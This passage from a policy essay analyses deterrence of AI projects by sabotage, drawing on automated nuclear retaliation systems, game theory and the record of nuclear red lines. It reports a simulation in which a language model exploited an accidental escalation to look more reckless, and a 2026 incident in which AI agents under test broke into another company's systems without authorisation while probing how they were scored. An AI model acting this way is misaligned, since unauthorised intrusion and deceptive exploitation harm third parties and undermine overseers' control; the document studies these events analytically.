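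Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning station on 26 September 1983 when satellites reported incoming American missiles. According to Hunt's *The Dead Hand*, a review of David Hoffman's book of the same name, Petrov disregarded standing protocol and reported the alert as a false alarm. He later explained that he had not expected a real first strike to begin with only five missiles. He was considering how likely an attack was in the first place, and a low likelihood of attack is why most of the alarms in the example are false. The designer of an automatic response could include a general estimate of that likelihood, but could account for the small number of missiles only by anticipating it.

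### Doomsday machines

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described the extreme case in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a computer deep underground, connected to sensors all over the United States, that would destroy all human life if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. The machine would be frightening and hard to stop, and it would work even if its owner lost his nerve. Kahn wanted to show that these qualities aren't enough. He thought the machine unacceptable even if it made deterrence as reliable as possible, because any failure would kill too many people too automatically.

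The closest real example was the Soviet system Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, which would have launched command rockets to transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles after an American attack. Witnesses disagree about how automatic it was. Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told an American interviewer in 1992 that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would set it off, with "no need for anyone to push a button". He added that the system was switched off and would be activated only in a crisis.

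In another interview that Hines and colleagues recorded, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov said that his team had designed these sensors, but that the chief of the general staff rejected the design on the advice of Korobushin, who had told the Americans that the system existed. General Andrian Danilevich also said that the Soviets had halted work on an automatic trigger because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that several other interviewees nonetheless said the Soviets had deployed it.

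In most later accounts, a person still had to decide whether to launch. The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, a review of the same book, says that the Soviets dropped the fully automatic version and in 1985 introduced one that relied on fairly junior officers in bunkers. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* summarizes what the journalist Nicholas Thompson reported in Wired in 2009. Once activated, the system looked for signs of a nuclear strike and then checked whether it could still reach the general staff. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to whoever was on duty, who could still decide against it. This agrees with Reiter's conclusion that Perimeter could not start a war by itself. This version seems better supported, though Korobushin's testimony leaves some doubt.

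Thompson also asked why the Soviets had kept Perimeter secret, when a doomsday machine is supposed to frighten the enemy. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) reprinted his answer that they were secretive by habit and feared the Americans would disable it, but had also built it "to deter themselves". A leader who was sure his country could still retaliate after its leaders were dead had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. One of Thompson's sources, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, said the system's purpose was to cool down "all these hotheads".

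Perimeter let Soviet leaders wait because it would respond to an attack that had already happened. Under MAIM, however, the deterrer has to act before the rival succeeds, so automating sabotage would only remove the time to check the evidence again. Detection would also be harder. Instruments can measure the light, radiation and shock of a nuclear explosion, but no instrument measures whether research has become fully autonomous.

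### An American dead hand?

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons might leave a president six minutes or less to respond to an attack. Their article, in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, proposed an American system in which the president would choose responses in advance, and AI would detect an attack, select one of those responses and direct the forces. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described this in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists as a proposal to give AI control of the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin themselves called it one of several risky options, alongside a sturdier second-strike force and a policy of preemption. O’Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the idea "should remain a dead issue".

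Five years later, their War on the Rocks article *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* described the system in more detail. It would have a manual mode, in which it advised the president, and an automatic mode, in which it carried out choices he had already made. Several algorithms of different designs would have to produce the same assessment each time, and a person would step in if they didn't. In a crisis the president could switch to automatic and tell the adversary that he had done so.

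Automating the response is close to Schelling's advice to leave oneself no choice. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), whose survey experiments Payne cites, found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because the systems reduce human control. However, a president who can switch the system on can presumably switch it off, so the threat's credibility would still depend on his nerve. To bind him fully, the designers would have to remove the off switch, which would also remove his protection against a false alarm.

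Official policy on nuclear weapons favours human control. In its 2022 nuclear posture review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. Neither statement covers an attack on a data centre, and the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, excludes cyber capabilities. A government could therefore automate the sabotage of AI projects without breaking any of these commitments, and officials may well be tempted to, because quiet sabotage seems minor compared with a missile launch.

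### Language models in a simulated crisis

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* offers some evidence of how AI systems might handle such decisions. Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced an intention and then privately chose one of about 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

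The threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions and 18 percent of uses of tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline and won 75 percent when there was one, because it became far more willing to escalate as time ran out. This is a worrying result for MAIM, which gives the deterrer a deadline. However, Payne notes that his scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

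Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases an accident had pushed GPT-5.2 there from an already extreme choice. Players who suffered accidents didn't always try to clear up the misunderstanding. In one game, Gemini reasoned that its accident had made it look more reckless than it was, and decided to exploit that impression to keep the territory it had gained. Against a player like that, an opponent would be taking a risk by assuming good faith, even after a real accident.

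Payne also concludes, on thin evidence, that credibility on both sides sped up the violence. Two copies of Claude that found each other credible reached nuclear use by turn 4 and finished by turn 7, but two equally credible copies of GPT-5.2 went on for 40 turns. Each pairing played only one game, so the difference could be due to the models or to chance.

The players were also models with an assigned role and nothing to lose, and human leaders may be far more cautious. Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The games are better evidence against letting such models make these decisions than evidence of what governments would do.

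### Who did it?

A government that promises to retaliate for sabotage has to know that sabotage took place and who did it. Saboteurs sometimes plant false evidence. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained clues pointing to North Korea, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A third state that was falling behind in AI could imitate one of the two leaders to get them to damage each other's projects.

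An intrusion can also happen without any government wanting it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. The research organisation METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the test scored them.

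Suppose the victim had been a Chinese laboratory, and Beijing had committed itself to answer sabotage within three days. The evidence might well have led investigators to an American company, and they would have identified the right country but mistaken the incident for a deliberate act. Washington could not have explained what had happened, because the company didn't yet know. Beijing could not have distinguished a sincere denial on the third day from a false one.

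A victim that retaliates has to choose whom to hit, so Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution doesn't help it. MAIM's openness could even make the victim more likely to hit the wrong target. If two governments have announced that they are ready to sabotage each other's data centres, each will suspect the other first when one of its own fails.

A mistaken response does less damage if it can be undone. If a supplier lets the licences on a rival's chips lapse automatically, it can renew them once it discovers its error, and the rival loses only some computing time. A government can't call back a missile, or malware that has already destroyed hardware. If it wants part of its response to be automatic, it would do best to choose something it can undo, although a rival will also find that easier to endure.

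## What if the threatened state binds itself too?

In the game so far, the target has only chosen whether to go ahead with its project. It can also change what the deterrer would gain or lose by sabotaging the project. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND sorts the ways of averting an attack on AI development into denial, punishment and positive inducement. Positive inducement means giving the rival reasons to prefer leaving the project alone.

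### Promising to retaliate

Retaliation increases the deterrer's losses from sabotage. A government that puts the danger at 0.5 has a net gain of 5.5 from ordinary sabotage, so it would do nothing if it expected to lose more than that from retaliation.

A state that is losing the race has less to lose from an exchange of attacks on AI projects, so retaliation in kind may not hurt it much. Mueller compares it to a chess player who happily gives up a rook for a queen. He thinks the target would probably have to threaten something worse than damage to the deterrer's AI industry. But the target would then face the same commitment problem as the deterrer. Once saboteurs have wrecked its data centre, a wider attack won't restore it and could start a war, so the target needs some way to commit itself. For those who prefer an American race to a world of MAIM, Delaney recommends that the United States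 commit credibly to severe retaliation. Mueller points out that some retaliation needs no commitment, because a state that has suffered an attack will want to carry it out anyway.

Threats of punishment are even weaker against deniable attacks. If the target would trace the sabotage to its source only 30 percent of the time, retaliation would have to harm the deterrer by more than about 18 to have the same effect. As Mueller notes, nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a state that expects a quieter attack to stay hidden is very hard to deter with threats of retaliation. He adds that attacks small enough to hide may achieve less. A pledge to retaliate should therefore protect the target much better from missile strikes than from the covert interference that rivals are most likely to attempt.

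RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises suggest that a government might be slow to identify its attacker. Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND ran seven two-hour games in which the players, some of them former federal officials, acted as American policymakers. In the scenario, China stirred up anger about AI and job losses, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. The players struggled to work out who was responsible and choose a response quickly enough to be useful. The test was hard because RAND had designed the scenario to blur protest, foreign influence and sabotage.

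### When both sides bind themselves

A target can also deter sabotage by raising the risk of war. In the example where the deterrer was certain of the danger and sabotage worked half the time, it would accept a risk of up to 7.1 percent. If the target announced that it would treat sabotage as an attack on its armed forces, and this raised the risk to 10 percent, the deterrer would lose 35.3 on average by sabotaging and 30 by doing nothing, so it would back down.

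The deterrer could respond by attaching a penalty of more than 5.3 to its own retreat. It would then act, and a target that knew this would stay out, because it would lose 13.25 on average by racing. But the target might already have bound itself to go ahead, for instance by staking its leader's reputation on being first. The possible results are these:

| | Deterrer will sabotage a race | Deterrer will do nothing |
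|---|---|---|
| **Target races** | Target −13.25, deterrer −35.3 | Target 20, deterrer −30 |
| **Target stays out** | Both 0 | Both 0 |

The sabotage game is close to the game of Chicken. A driver who throws out his steering wheel wins if the other driver sees it and can still swerve, but if both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. Each government, too, would rather give way than enter a conflict with a rival that has bound itself, so each wants to bind itself first.

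If the two governments try independently and each succeeds 70 percent of the time, both end up locked in 49 percent of the time. Only one succeeds 42 percent of the time, and neither succeeds 9 percent of the time.

*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), by the economist Vincent Crawford, builds on Schelling's work to explain why sensible bargainers would run such a risk. In Crawford's model, each bargainer can announce a demand and try to stick to it before he knows how much he would lose by backing down. He then learns his own loss, but not the other's, and decides whether to hold out. If both losses turn out to be high, the talks fail, even though both bargainers would have gained from a deal. Each demand was still reasonable given what the bargainer knew when he made it.

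A simpler version, with a fixed chance of success, shows why each side is tempted to try to bind itself. Two governments are negotiating limits on AI, and an agreement is worth 10 in total. If neither binds itself, they get 5 each. If only one does, it gets 9 and its rival gets 1. If both do, there is no agreement and each gets 0. Suppose each attempt independently succeeds 70 percent of the time. If the rival tries, a government can expect 2.2 by staying flexible and 2.55 by also trying. If the rival doesn't try, a government gets 5 by staying flexible and can expect 7.8 by trying. So each government does better by trying, whatever the other does, but when both try, each can expect only about half of what it would have had if neither had tried.

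A state is most tempted to bind itself when giving way would be very bad for it. If the bound side demanded only 8, leaving 2 for the other, staying flexible would be the better reply to a rival trying to bind itself. A government that sees second place in AI as subjugation is closer to the case where the bound side demands 9.

Both sides are more careful when failed talks would hurt them both. If each lost 5 when the talks failed, a government would want to bind itself only if its rival didn't. When neither knows what the other will do and both reason the same way, each tries to bind itself 57 percent of the time, and they collide 16 percent of the time.

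Seventy percent is probably too high for real governments, since Reiter found that leaders avoid binding themselves or leave themselves a way out. If each government bound itself 30 percent of the time, both would be locked in only 9 percent of the time. Governments also watch each other, and one that sees its rival commit firmly in public can hold back. Secret commitments, such as standing orders that only the military knows about, are more likely to collide.

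### Hardening against sabotage

Protecting a project lowers the chance that sabotage works. In the example with the danger at 0.5 and a cost of 2, the deterrer no longer wants to sabotage the project once this chance falls below about 13 percent. Mueller lists deception, concealment, tougher buildings and software, defences that intercept attacks, and spare capacity that lets a project recover. These measures depend little on credibility, because the target puts them in place beforehand and doesn't have to convince anyone that it will act later.

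However, the target pays for defenses whether or not an attack comes, and they may slow its research. An AI industry has many weak points, from chip factories and power lines to the people who work in it, and an attacker can choose whichever the target has neglected. Mueller adds that denial works only if the attack costs something. Quiet interference at a cost of 0.2 would still be worthwhile if it worked 1.4 percent of the time, so even excellent security wouldn't stop rivals from trying.

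*Against racing to AGI* warned that a project which resists cyberattack leaves missiles as the only threat. The game shows how this could happen. For a deterrer that puts the danger at 0.5, ordinary sabotage has a net benefit of 5.5. A missile strike that costs 10 and works 80 percent of the time has a net benefit of only 2, so the deterrer chooses sabotage. If better security cuts the chance that sabotage works to 10 percent, sabotage is no longer worthwhile, but the strike still has a net benefit of 2, so the deterrer launches the missiles.

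A less worried deterrer, one that put the danger at 0.3, would do nothing, because the strike would be worse for it than the loss it averted. Better computer security therefore protects the target from a moderately worried deterrer but may provoke a missile strike from a very worried one. The target can't easily tell which kind it faces.

Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM shouldn't want AI developers to aim for level 5, the top level of RAND's security scale, meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. With weaker security, rivals could see more of what the developers were doing, and a cyberattack would be enough to stop them. But Barnett and Scher point out that security must still be strong enough to keep out terrorists.

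The target could also protect itself against missiles. In the example with the danger at 0.5, a strike stops being worthwhile once its chance of success falls below 67 percent, and spreading the computing hardware over many sites might lower the chance that far. Mueller thinks the American AI industry is already hard to attack effectively because of its size and variety. If so, a project is in the most danger when its software is secure but its hardware is still in a few large buildings. A government hardening its AI industry would therefore do better to disperse the hardware before securing the software, although a rival that saw this happening might attack before the work was finished.

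Mueller argues that most protective measures don't make a rival insecure, because they add little offensive power. This is true of a bunker around an ordinary data centre. But if the deterrer fears what the project will produce, it will also fear losing its only means of stopping the project. Mueller also counts attacking first to destroy the means of sabotage as a form of denial, and recognises that this could lead to a major war between the United States and China.

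### The promise that goes with a threat

The sabotage game shows the importance of Schelling's point that a threat needs a matching assurance. In the earlier example, racing is worth 7.5 to the target and the slower path is worth 12, as long as only racers suffer sabotage. If the target expects sabotage whichever path it takes, the slower path is worth only 3.5, so the target races. More effective sabotage doesn't change this unless it is certain to succeed, because it spoils the slower path just as often. The target will choose the slower path only if it thinks the chance of facing sabotage there is below about 53 percent.

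A deterrer may find it hard to make both its threat to attack and its promise to hold back believable. The political scientist Reid Pauly, whom Mueller cites, calls this the "assurance dilemma" in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). A deterrer that puts implants in a rival's data centres and gives its officers standing orders to use them shows that it can carry out its threat. But the target has to live with the implants even if it complies, and may doubt that the officers will leave them unused. The deterrer's commitment to attack if a rival crosses the line also doesn't bind it to hold back otherwise.

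Governments can misread reassurance, too. Michael Swaine's *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation he helped organise, in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A deterrer that moved its cyber forces back from a rival's networks might likewise appear to be regrouping for a larger attack.

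### What the target can promise

The target may try to persuade the deterrer that it has little to fear. In the example with the danger at 0.5, the deterrer stops wanting to sabotage the project when the loss it expects from the project's success falls from 30 to below 8, so halving that loss would not be enough.

The target would have to keep its promise after becoming powerful enough to break it. Delaney considers an American pledge not to use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government. He thinks it could help a little, but can hardly imagine the United States binding itself for a time when international pressure no longer affected it. He mentions the possibility of writing the pledge into the AI's specifications, so that the AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a successor without this safeguard. He doubts that Washington would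 accept this. The restriction also would not reassure a deterrer that feared the developers would lose control of the system.

A state can instead reassure its rival by leaving its data centres vulnerable, so that it can't easily exploit its lead. Mueller discusses this as a reason to leave American AI infrastructure open to attack, which is close to what *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends. He points out that the rival must believe it could do enough damage to matter, which is doubtful when a large industry owned by several companies has so much spare capacity. A state also can't make its computers both safe from attack and vulnerable enough to reassure its rival.

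Mueller also recommends ordinary inducements, such as sharing technology, which he thinks work best when the benefits continue only as long as the other side behaves well. They can address the kind of desperation that led Japan to war in 1941, when its leaders saw peace as worse than a war they would probably lose. But he warns that reputations change slowly and that a rival will believe actions over words. His least demanding suggestion is that a state in the lead should avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for it. Unfortunately, he says, companies seeking investors have more say in this than the government does.

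### Can both sides hold back?

Assurances between rivals help only if each side would hold back once it trusted the other. *Against racing to AGI* presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Assurances don't help here, because a state certain that its rival would hold back would still gain by racing.

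The paper objects that this leaves out the dangers of racing. Suppose each state that races adds a risk of catastrophe that lowers both states' payoffs by 1.5. Racing alone is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. But if the rival races, racing is worth −1 and holding back −1.5. Each state would therefore hold back if it trusted the other to, and race if it didn't. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

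Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the assurance game, restraint is rational only if each state has good reason to expect it from the other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends his model of the race to include the accumulating dangers of misuse, misalignment and proliferation, and concludes that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

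RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models how the trust might arise. Each state first decides how closely to supervise its own AI companies. Then, until AGI arrives, it repeatedly chooses whether to comply with the agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. RAND concludes that a state without domestic oversight can't credibly promise restraint even if it wants to, because it doesn't know what its own companies are doing. Restraint can also fail when one state merely doubts that the other will allow inspection. Whether an agreement is possible depends on the state that finds transparency more burdensome, so RAND suggests that its rival might help it build the necessary oversight.

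In RAND's model, fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, but not cheating by a state that mainly wants to be first. Inspection has to deter that state, and it becomes less useful as AGI approaches because little time remains to punish a cheat. RAND concludes that only penalties that take effect after AGI arrives might still work at that point. Manheim's proposed pact would impose this kind of penalty by having the future superintelligence punish whoever broke the treaty. A deterrer that planned to fall back on sabotage if inspection failed would have a similar problem, since in the sabotage game an attack is also least likely to work late in the project.

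### RAND's alternatives to MAIM

Mazarr combines several of these moves in a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as possible about foreign AI programs and keep investing in AI so that it didn't fall decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make its AI industry and its society resilient by dispersing and hiding computing facilities, defending critical infrastructure and preparing to operate during disruptions. It would also keep the ability to retaliate with a wide range of tools. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backwards, because the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

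His strategy would make attacks less tempting and less useful, and it relies on a promise only as a starting point. But its parts partly conflict, because neither side will be very reassured if each hides its computing facilities while trying to learn everything about the other's. Each side's effort not to fall behind may also look to the other like an attempt to get ahead.

Frelinger and Mueller take a similar view in their AGI Rideout strategy. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI might give its adversaries. In RAND's podcast interview *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller said that the belief in a winner-takes-all race distracts governments from stabilising the competition.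 Frelinger added that governments acting on expectations about the future can easily misunderstand each other and frighten themselves.

In the sabotage game, Rideout would make attacks on American projects less likely to work. It would also reduce the loss the United States expected from a rival's success, giving Washington less reason to attack others. James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, thinks this loss is already smaller than many people fear. He argues that AGI is unlikely to make a first strike reliable against a nuclear state that has deployed its forces well, so such a state could still resist coercion. A government that believed this could tolerate a rival reaching AGI first.

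Rideout would weaken MAIM as a restraint on the race. If a state can survive its rival's success, its threat to sabotage the project becomes less credible, and if both states are resilient, neither has much reason to stop racing. Better defences would also do little against a superintelligence that escaped its developers' control. Rideout is therefore most attractive to people who worry more about a war over AI than about the AI itself.

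RAND has begun to study these questions with a game called Breakwater, introduced in *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). RAND designed it to explore when competitors in the AI race would use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, and what makes the competition more or less stable. It presents the lessons of the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. One question is how players' beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks they will take. This matters for Rideout because the strategy can calm a government only if that government believes it would have time to adapt.

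## What does the record of red lines and preventive attacks show?

The closest evidence on how governments make and carry out such threats comes from their efforts to stop rivals from getting nuclear weapons. MAIM's proponents also cite this history. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) mentions that Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American preemption in Iran. The two cases ended differently, since the United States bombed Iran but did not attack China's program.

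| Case | Threat beforehand | Did the threatener use force? | What the target did |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1961–64 | None in public | No | Tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | No specific public threat | Yes | Began a larger, secret program |
| North Korea, 1994 | Pressure and military preparations | No | Froze plutonium production in a deal |
| North Korea, 2002–06 | Vague public warnings | No | Tested a bomb in 2006 |
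| Syria's reactor, 2007 | None | Yes | Bulldozed the site |
| Iran, Stuxnet, to 2010 | None | Yes, in secret | Replaced the damaged machines |
| Iran, 2012 | Public line at an amount of uranium | No | Stayed below it for years |
| Syria's chemical weapons, 2012–13 | Public but loosely worded line | Not until 2017 | Used them, then gave up its declared stock |
| Iran, 2025 | Public deadline for a deal | Yes | Shut inspectors out of the bombed sites |

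Before 2025, the governments that attacked had made no specific threat beforehand, and most of those that made threats didn't attack. The threats may still have been serious, because a government has no need to attack if its threat works. A government planning a surprise attack also has reason not to announce it. MAIM would have states announce that they are ready to sabotage, which would give the target time to prepare.

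### Attacks without warning

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes how Israel approached Iran in 1977 about jointly attacking Iraq's nuclear facilities. Iran declined, but its aircraft slightly damaged the Osirak reactor in 1980, soon after Iraq invaded. Israel destroyed the reactor in June 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin declared only after that attack that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction.

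This doctrine should have been highly credible, since Israel had just acted on it. Syria nevertheless began building a reactor in secret, with North Korean help. In 2007 Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. He thought the mission would be easy, but expected that attacking a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". His intelligence agencies were much more confident that the building was a reactor than that Syria had a weapons program. In the sabotage game's terms, q was close to 1, r was uncertain, and Bush thought s too high. Israel, which had more to lose from a Syrian bomb, attacked in September. It then stayed silent so that President Assad would not feel obliged to retaliate, and he didn't.

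Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor shows how hard it is to judge success. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear program afterwards, which counts in the attack's favour. But *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 International Security policy brief by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, reports evidence that Iraq wanted Osirak to provide the know-how for a later reactor that inspectors would not monitor, not to make plutonium for weapons. The attack triggered a far more determined effort, and by the 1991 Gulf War Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. American bombing in that war missed some of the facilities because Washington didn't know about them.

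Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target is. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly, and an attack may convince it that it needs the bomb. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis and counts only three attacks aimed narrowly at a nuclear program. If it holds for AI, American and Chinese developers would be poor targets for sabotage, since thousands of their engineers know how to train a large model.

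Stuxnet most closely resembled the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder. Iranian engineers at first didn't know why their centrifuges were failing, so the sabotage conveyed no demand. They replaced the machines, and Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing. Iran also invested in its own cyber forces. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over attacks on American banks between 2011 and 2013, and many analysts regarded those attacks as partly retaliation for Stuxnet.

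A government that weighs a preventive attack carefully may decide against it, as the United States did with China in 1964. Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and his administration's options included sending Taiwanese saboteurs and using tactical nuclear weapons. In 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about restraining China, without success. Then a State Department study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance much, and in September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested a bomb the next month. The Americans had known what China was building, so they had little of the uncertainty about r that hampers a saboteur of AI projects. They decided that A was smaller than Kennedy had feared and that stopping the Chinese bomb was not worth a war.

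MAIM's proponents expect superintelligence to be far more dangerous than the first Chinese bomb, but in 1964 the alarming forecast lost the argument.

### Threats that went unfulfilled

In 1994 North Korea obstructed inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, and removed fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon. Washington sought sanctions, which North Korea said would mean war. The Pentagon planned a strike on Yongbyon and prepared to send more troops to South Korea. Defense Secretary William Perry later said the United States had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

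The threat may have helped, but North Korea also received compensation. Although it had no usable nuclear weapon, it could have retaliated against an American attack by shelling Seoul, causing heavy losses.

The agreement collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and extracted the plutonium. In 2003 Bush said that the United States would not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea, but he didn't say what he would do about them, and he was fighting a war in Iraq. North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. Bush then warned it against passing nuclear weapons or material to others. Within a year he learned that North Korea had been helping Syria build its reactor, mostly before the warning, and he kept negotiating with Pyongyang.

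Israel drew a much more precise line in September 2012, when Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and marked a red line on it. Iran was not to accumulate enough medium-enriched uranium for one weapon, which analysts put at about 240 kilograms enriched to 20 percent. President Obama's line was that Iran must not get a weapon. Hymans and Gratias compare the two positions and argue that Netanyahu's implicitly treats having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb as practically equivalent to having the bomb.

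Iran converted part of its medium-enriched uranium into a form used for reactor fuel and kept the remainder below the line. An interim agreement in late 2013 then required it to dispose of the rest. This episode is probably the best evidence that a precise red line can work. Everyone, including Iran, could see where the line was because the IAEA regularly reported the size of the stock in kilograms. But sanctions and the prospect of a deal also gave Iran reasons to be careful. And while it respected the line, it installed thousands more centrifuges, which shortened the time it would need to cross it. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, criticises the early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb for concentrating too much on where to set a line. He thinks that policymakers prefer tangible indicators and neglect the other side's goals.

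After the United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, Iran resumed enriching uranium to higher levels. In *A Redline for Iran?*, Brewer and Miller quote President Biden's 2021 promise that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon "on my watch" and his envoy's warning about Iranian advances that came "too close for comfort". Iran began enriching to 60 percent that year and had crossed Netanyahu's old red line by 2022. By then, neither Israel nor the United States had attacked its nuclear sites from the air. Iran had not built a weapon either, so the vague threats may have kept it from taking the last step but not from getting close. MIRI has a similar worry about salami slicing in AI research.

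Obama's red line on Syria's chemical weapons is the best-known case of a leader using his discretion after a public threat. In August 2012 he said that moving or using a large quantity of these weapons would cross a red line and change his calculus. A year later a sarin attack killed more than 1,400 people near Damascus, by the American government's estimate. Obama prepared to strike and then, on 31 August 2013, announced that he would first ask Congress for approval. The British parliament had just voted against taking part, and Congress looked likely to refuse as well. Before it voted, Russia proposed that Syria give up the weapons. By June 2014 international inspectors had overseen the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

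Critics took this as proof that Obama's threat was hollow, but Assad gave up weapons that a few days of missile strikes would not have destroyed, while an American attack was still possible. He evidently kept or remade some, because his forces used sarin again in April 2017. President Trump, who had made no such threat himself, fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base within three days. A rival could not have predicted either president's response from the wording of the red line, which is a problem for a strategy of sabotage.

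### Iran since June 2025

In the spring of 2025 Trump gave Iran about two months to reach a nuclear deal and said there would be bombing if it didn't. The demand kept changing. In April his negotiator suggested that Iran could keep low-level enrichment, and a day later that it had to end all enrichment. Israel attacked on 13 June, just after the deadline by Trump's count and two days before the next scheduled round of talks. On 19 June the White House said Trump would decide within two weeks whether to join the attack. American bombers struck three nuclear sites on 22 June.

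So the threat was credible in that Trump carried it out, but it had not persuaded Iran to comply. Iran may have doubted him, or it may have preferred the risk of an attack to giving up enrichment. The unclear terms made either more likely.

The attacks severely disrupted monitoring. In November 2025, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors had returned to many of the sites that had escaped attack (IAEA, 2025). They have not been back to the bombed ones. On 28 February 2026, during another round of negotiations, the United States and Israel began a much larger war, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the war included hits on nuclear facilities, while The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end 'stonewalling' on nuclear site inspections* (2026) says there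 have been no major strikes on them since June 2025. Both could be right if the later hits were minor.

Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged facilities, according to Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes* (2026). This suggests that the attacks have at least delayed the program. But the agency last verified Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent before the June 2025 bombing, and it doesn't know what has become of it. The agency estimates that this stock, if enriched further, could be enough for up to ten weapons, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). A deterrer that wrecked a rival's data centres might similarly lose track of the chips, models and researchers that survived.

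Iran says it won't admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war has definitively ended. In November Iran, Russia and China jointly declared that full inspections would also depend on credible guarantees against further attacks, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). Washington wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment. Iran's top security official says the material will not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

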